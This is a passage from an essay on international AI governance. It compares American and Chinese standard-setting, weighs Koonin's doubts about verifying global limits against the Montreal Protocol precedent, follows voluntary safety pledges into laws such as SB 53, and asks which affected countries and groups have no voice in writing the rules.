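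A rival centre of rule-making weakens private schemes led by American companies mainly by giving others an alternative. If an American body refuses to certify a model, a government in Africa or South-East Asia that follows standards from Shanghai can buy a Chinese model instead, and the American certificate loses some of its value. Developers in the American scheme will complain that strict rules drive away customers without making the world safer. China can also offer poorer countries cheap models, training and computing power, while a safety certificate by itself gives them very little.

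Suspicion makes cooperation harder. When American executives called for a slowdown in September 2026, Chinese officials dismissed their warnings as "fearmongering". Tom's Hardware's *AI leaders clash over safety fears* reports that *Global Times*, a state-run newspaper, called the demands a way to contain China's development. Chinese developers have some reason to distrust rules written by competitors whose government restricts their access to chips.

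Specialists still work together. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report from the Chinese-led World Internet Conference, had a co-leader from the University of Cambridge. Its contributors included people from Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent, as well as from SaferAI and AI Safety Connect, two signatories of the Paris Call. The report examined 24 countries and found most of them weaker at evaluation, verification and accountability than at setting up institutions. Fewer than 30 percent had reasonably stable arrangements for sharing incident and near-miss reports. The report recommends coordinated checks on whether companies have kept their safety commitments. A common incident form or test method could therefore serve both centres, even if they never agree on who should run the system.

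A third group of countries wants a more formal arrangement. In September, twenty governments, including Canada, Germany, South Africa and Turkey, asked UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crossed a capability threshold. On the same day, President Trump told the UN that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI (Karadeglija, 2026, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*). Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, hopes to have a global agreement ready for the G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027 (Associated Press, 2026, *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles*).

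### Verification and self-interest

The physicist Steven Koonin (2026), in *Regulating AI Development*, argues that global limits on AI development will fail however well governments design them. He gives three reasons:

- **Verification.** Nuclear inspectors can look for enrichment plants and uranium. A data centre that trains a dangerous model looks much like one that forecasts the weather, and anyone can copy the finished model in seconds.
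- **Self-interest.** Countries keep agreements while doing so is cheap. AI brings military as well as economic power, so the temptation to cheat grows as models improve. Open societies would comply where others could see it, while closed ones could pretend to.
- **Benefits.** Few people lose when a country gives up nuclear weapons, but doctors, farmers and software developers would all lose from limits on AI.

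Koonin would instead require American developers to keep detailed records that a government body can inspect. He would pursue international agreements only on narrow subjects, using the screening of DNA orders as a model. A person who wants to make a dangerous virus may have to order DNA from a company, which can compare the order with a list of known pathogens. Koonin suggests similar agreements on AI that designs biological or chemical weapons and on attacks against the systems that control nuclear weapons.

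His point about verification is strong for small models but weaker at the frontier. His example is a model with 70 billion parameters trained on rented computers, whereas the largest training runs need huge data centres, a lot of electricity and chips that only a few companies can make. Inspectors could find these sites, but they would need access to the computers to know what was running on them.

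Trade restrictions can also give countries a self-interested reason to join an agreement. The 1987 Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer did this by restricting trade with countries that stayed out, and every UN member eventually joined. Koonin instead compares AI with climate agreements, whose results have fallen far short of their aims. The Montreal Protocol is an imperfect comparison for AI, because the chemicals it covered had substitutes and little military value. Governments could still try a similar approach by selling advanced chips only to countries whose developers accept inspections, though this would have little effect on a country that can make its own chips.

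Defenders of voluntary pledges make the more modest claim that pledges provide wording for later laws and help companies anticipate them. The record partly supports this. In 2024 the Seoul signatories promised to publish safety policies, and in 2025 the EU code and California's SB 53 both required developers to write them. The Paris Call also refers to the Seoul commitments as groundwork. Braithwaite and Drahos found that pledges came before laws in other industries too. However, Anthropic and OpenAI had safety policies before Seoul, so legislators might have copied those even if the summit had never happened.

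Legislators can also copy a pledge's weaknesses. SB 53, like the Seoul commitments, lets each company set its own thresholds. A vague pledge may do lasting damage if legislators take it as the most that companies can accept. The specific parts of a pledge are more useful to legislators. A government could fairly easily turn the Paris Call's shared format for test results into a legal duty, but would struggle to do the same with a principle that AI must serve people and the environment.

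### Who has no voice

Most of the people these rules affect had no part in writing them. The Brussels effect can improve a product for people in Kenya or Brazil, or may make it worse if a rule suits only European conditions, but those people cannot vote in European elections. The six governments that signed the Paris Call are Bahrain and five wealthy Western democracies. Sierra Leone attended the meeting but was not among the first signatories. The Dumfries talks included companies, governments and academics but were confidential, so outsiders cannot tell which proposals the companies rejected.

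Even rich allies have little say over decisions made in Washington. In June, a directive took two of Anthropic's models offline, and the dispute over it increased European distrust of American dominance in AI, according to SecurityWeek. European customers had no vote on the directive and no obvious court in which to challenge it.

Giving a government a seat does not necessarily give its people a say either. The World AI Cooperation Organization might give poorer countries more influence than the American schemes do, but a government that uses AI to watch its critics will not represent them there. Ayres and Braithwaite's idea of giving a public-interest group a seat would be harder to apply across borders, because no single group can represent workers in one country, patients in another and the people whose data trained the model. The organisers could at least publish drafts, pay the travel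 costs of groups from poorer countries and explain why they rejected a proposal. Neither the Paris Call nor the Dumfries House Principles came with a public record of drafts and reasons for rejecting proposals.
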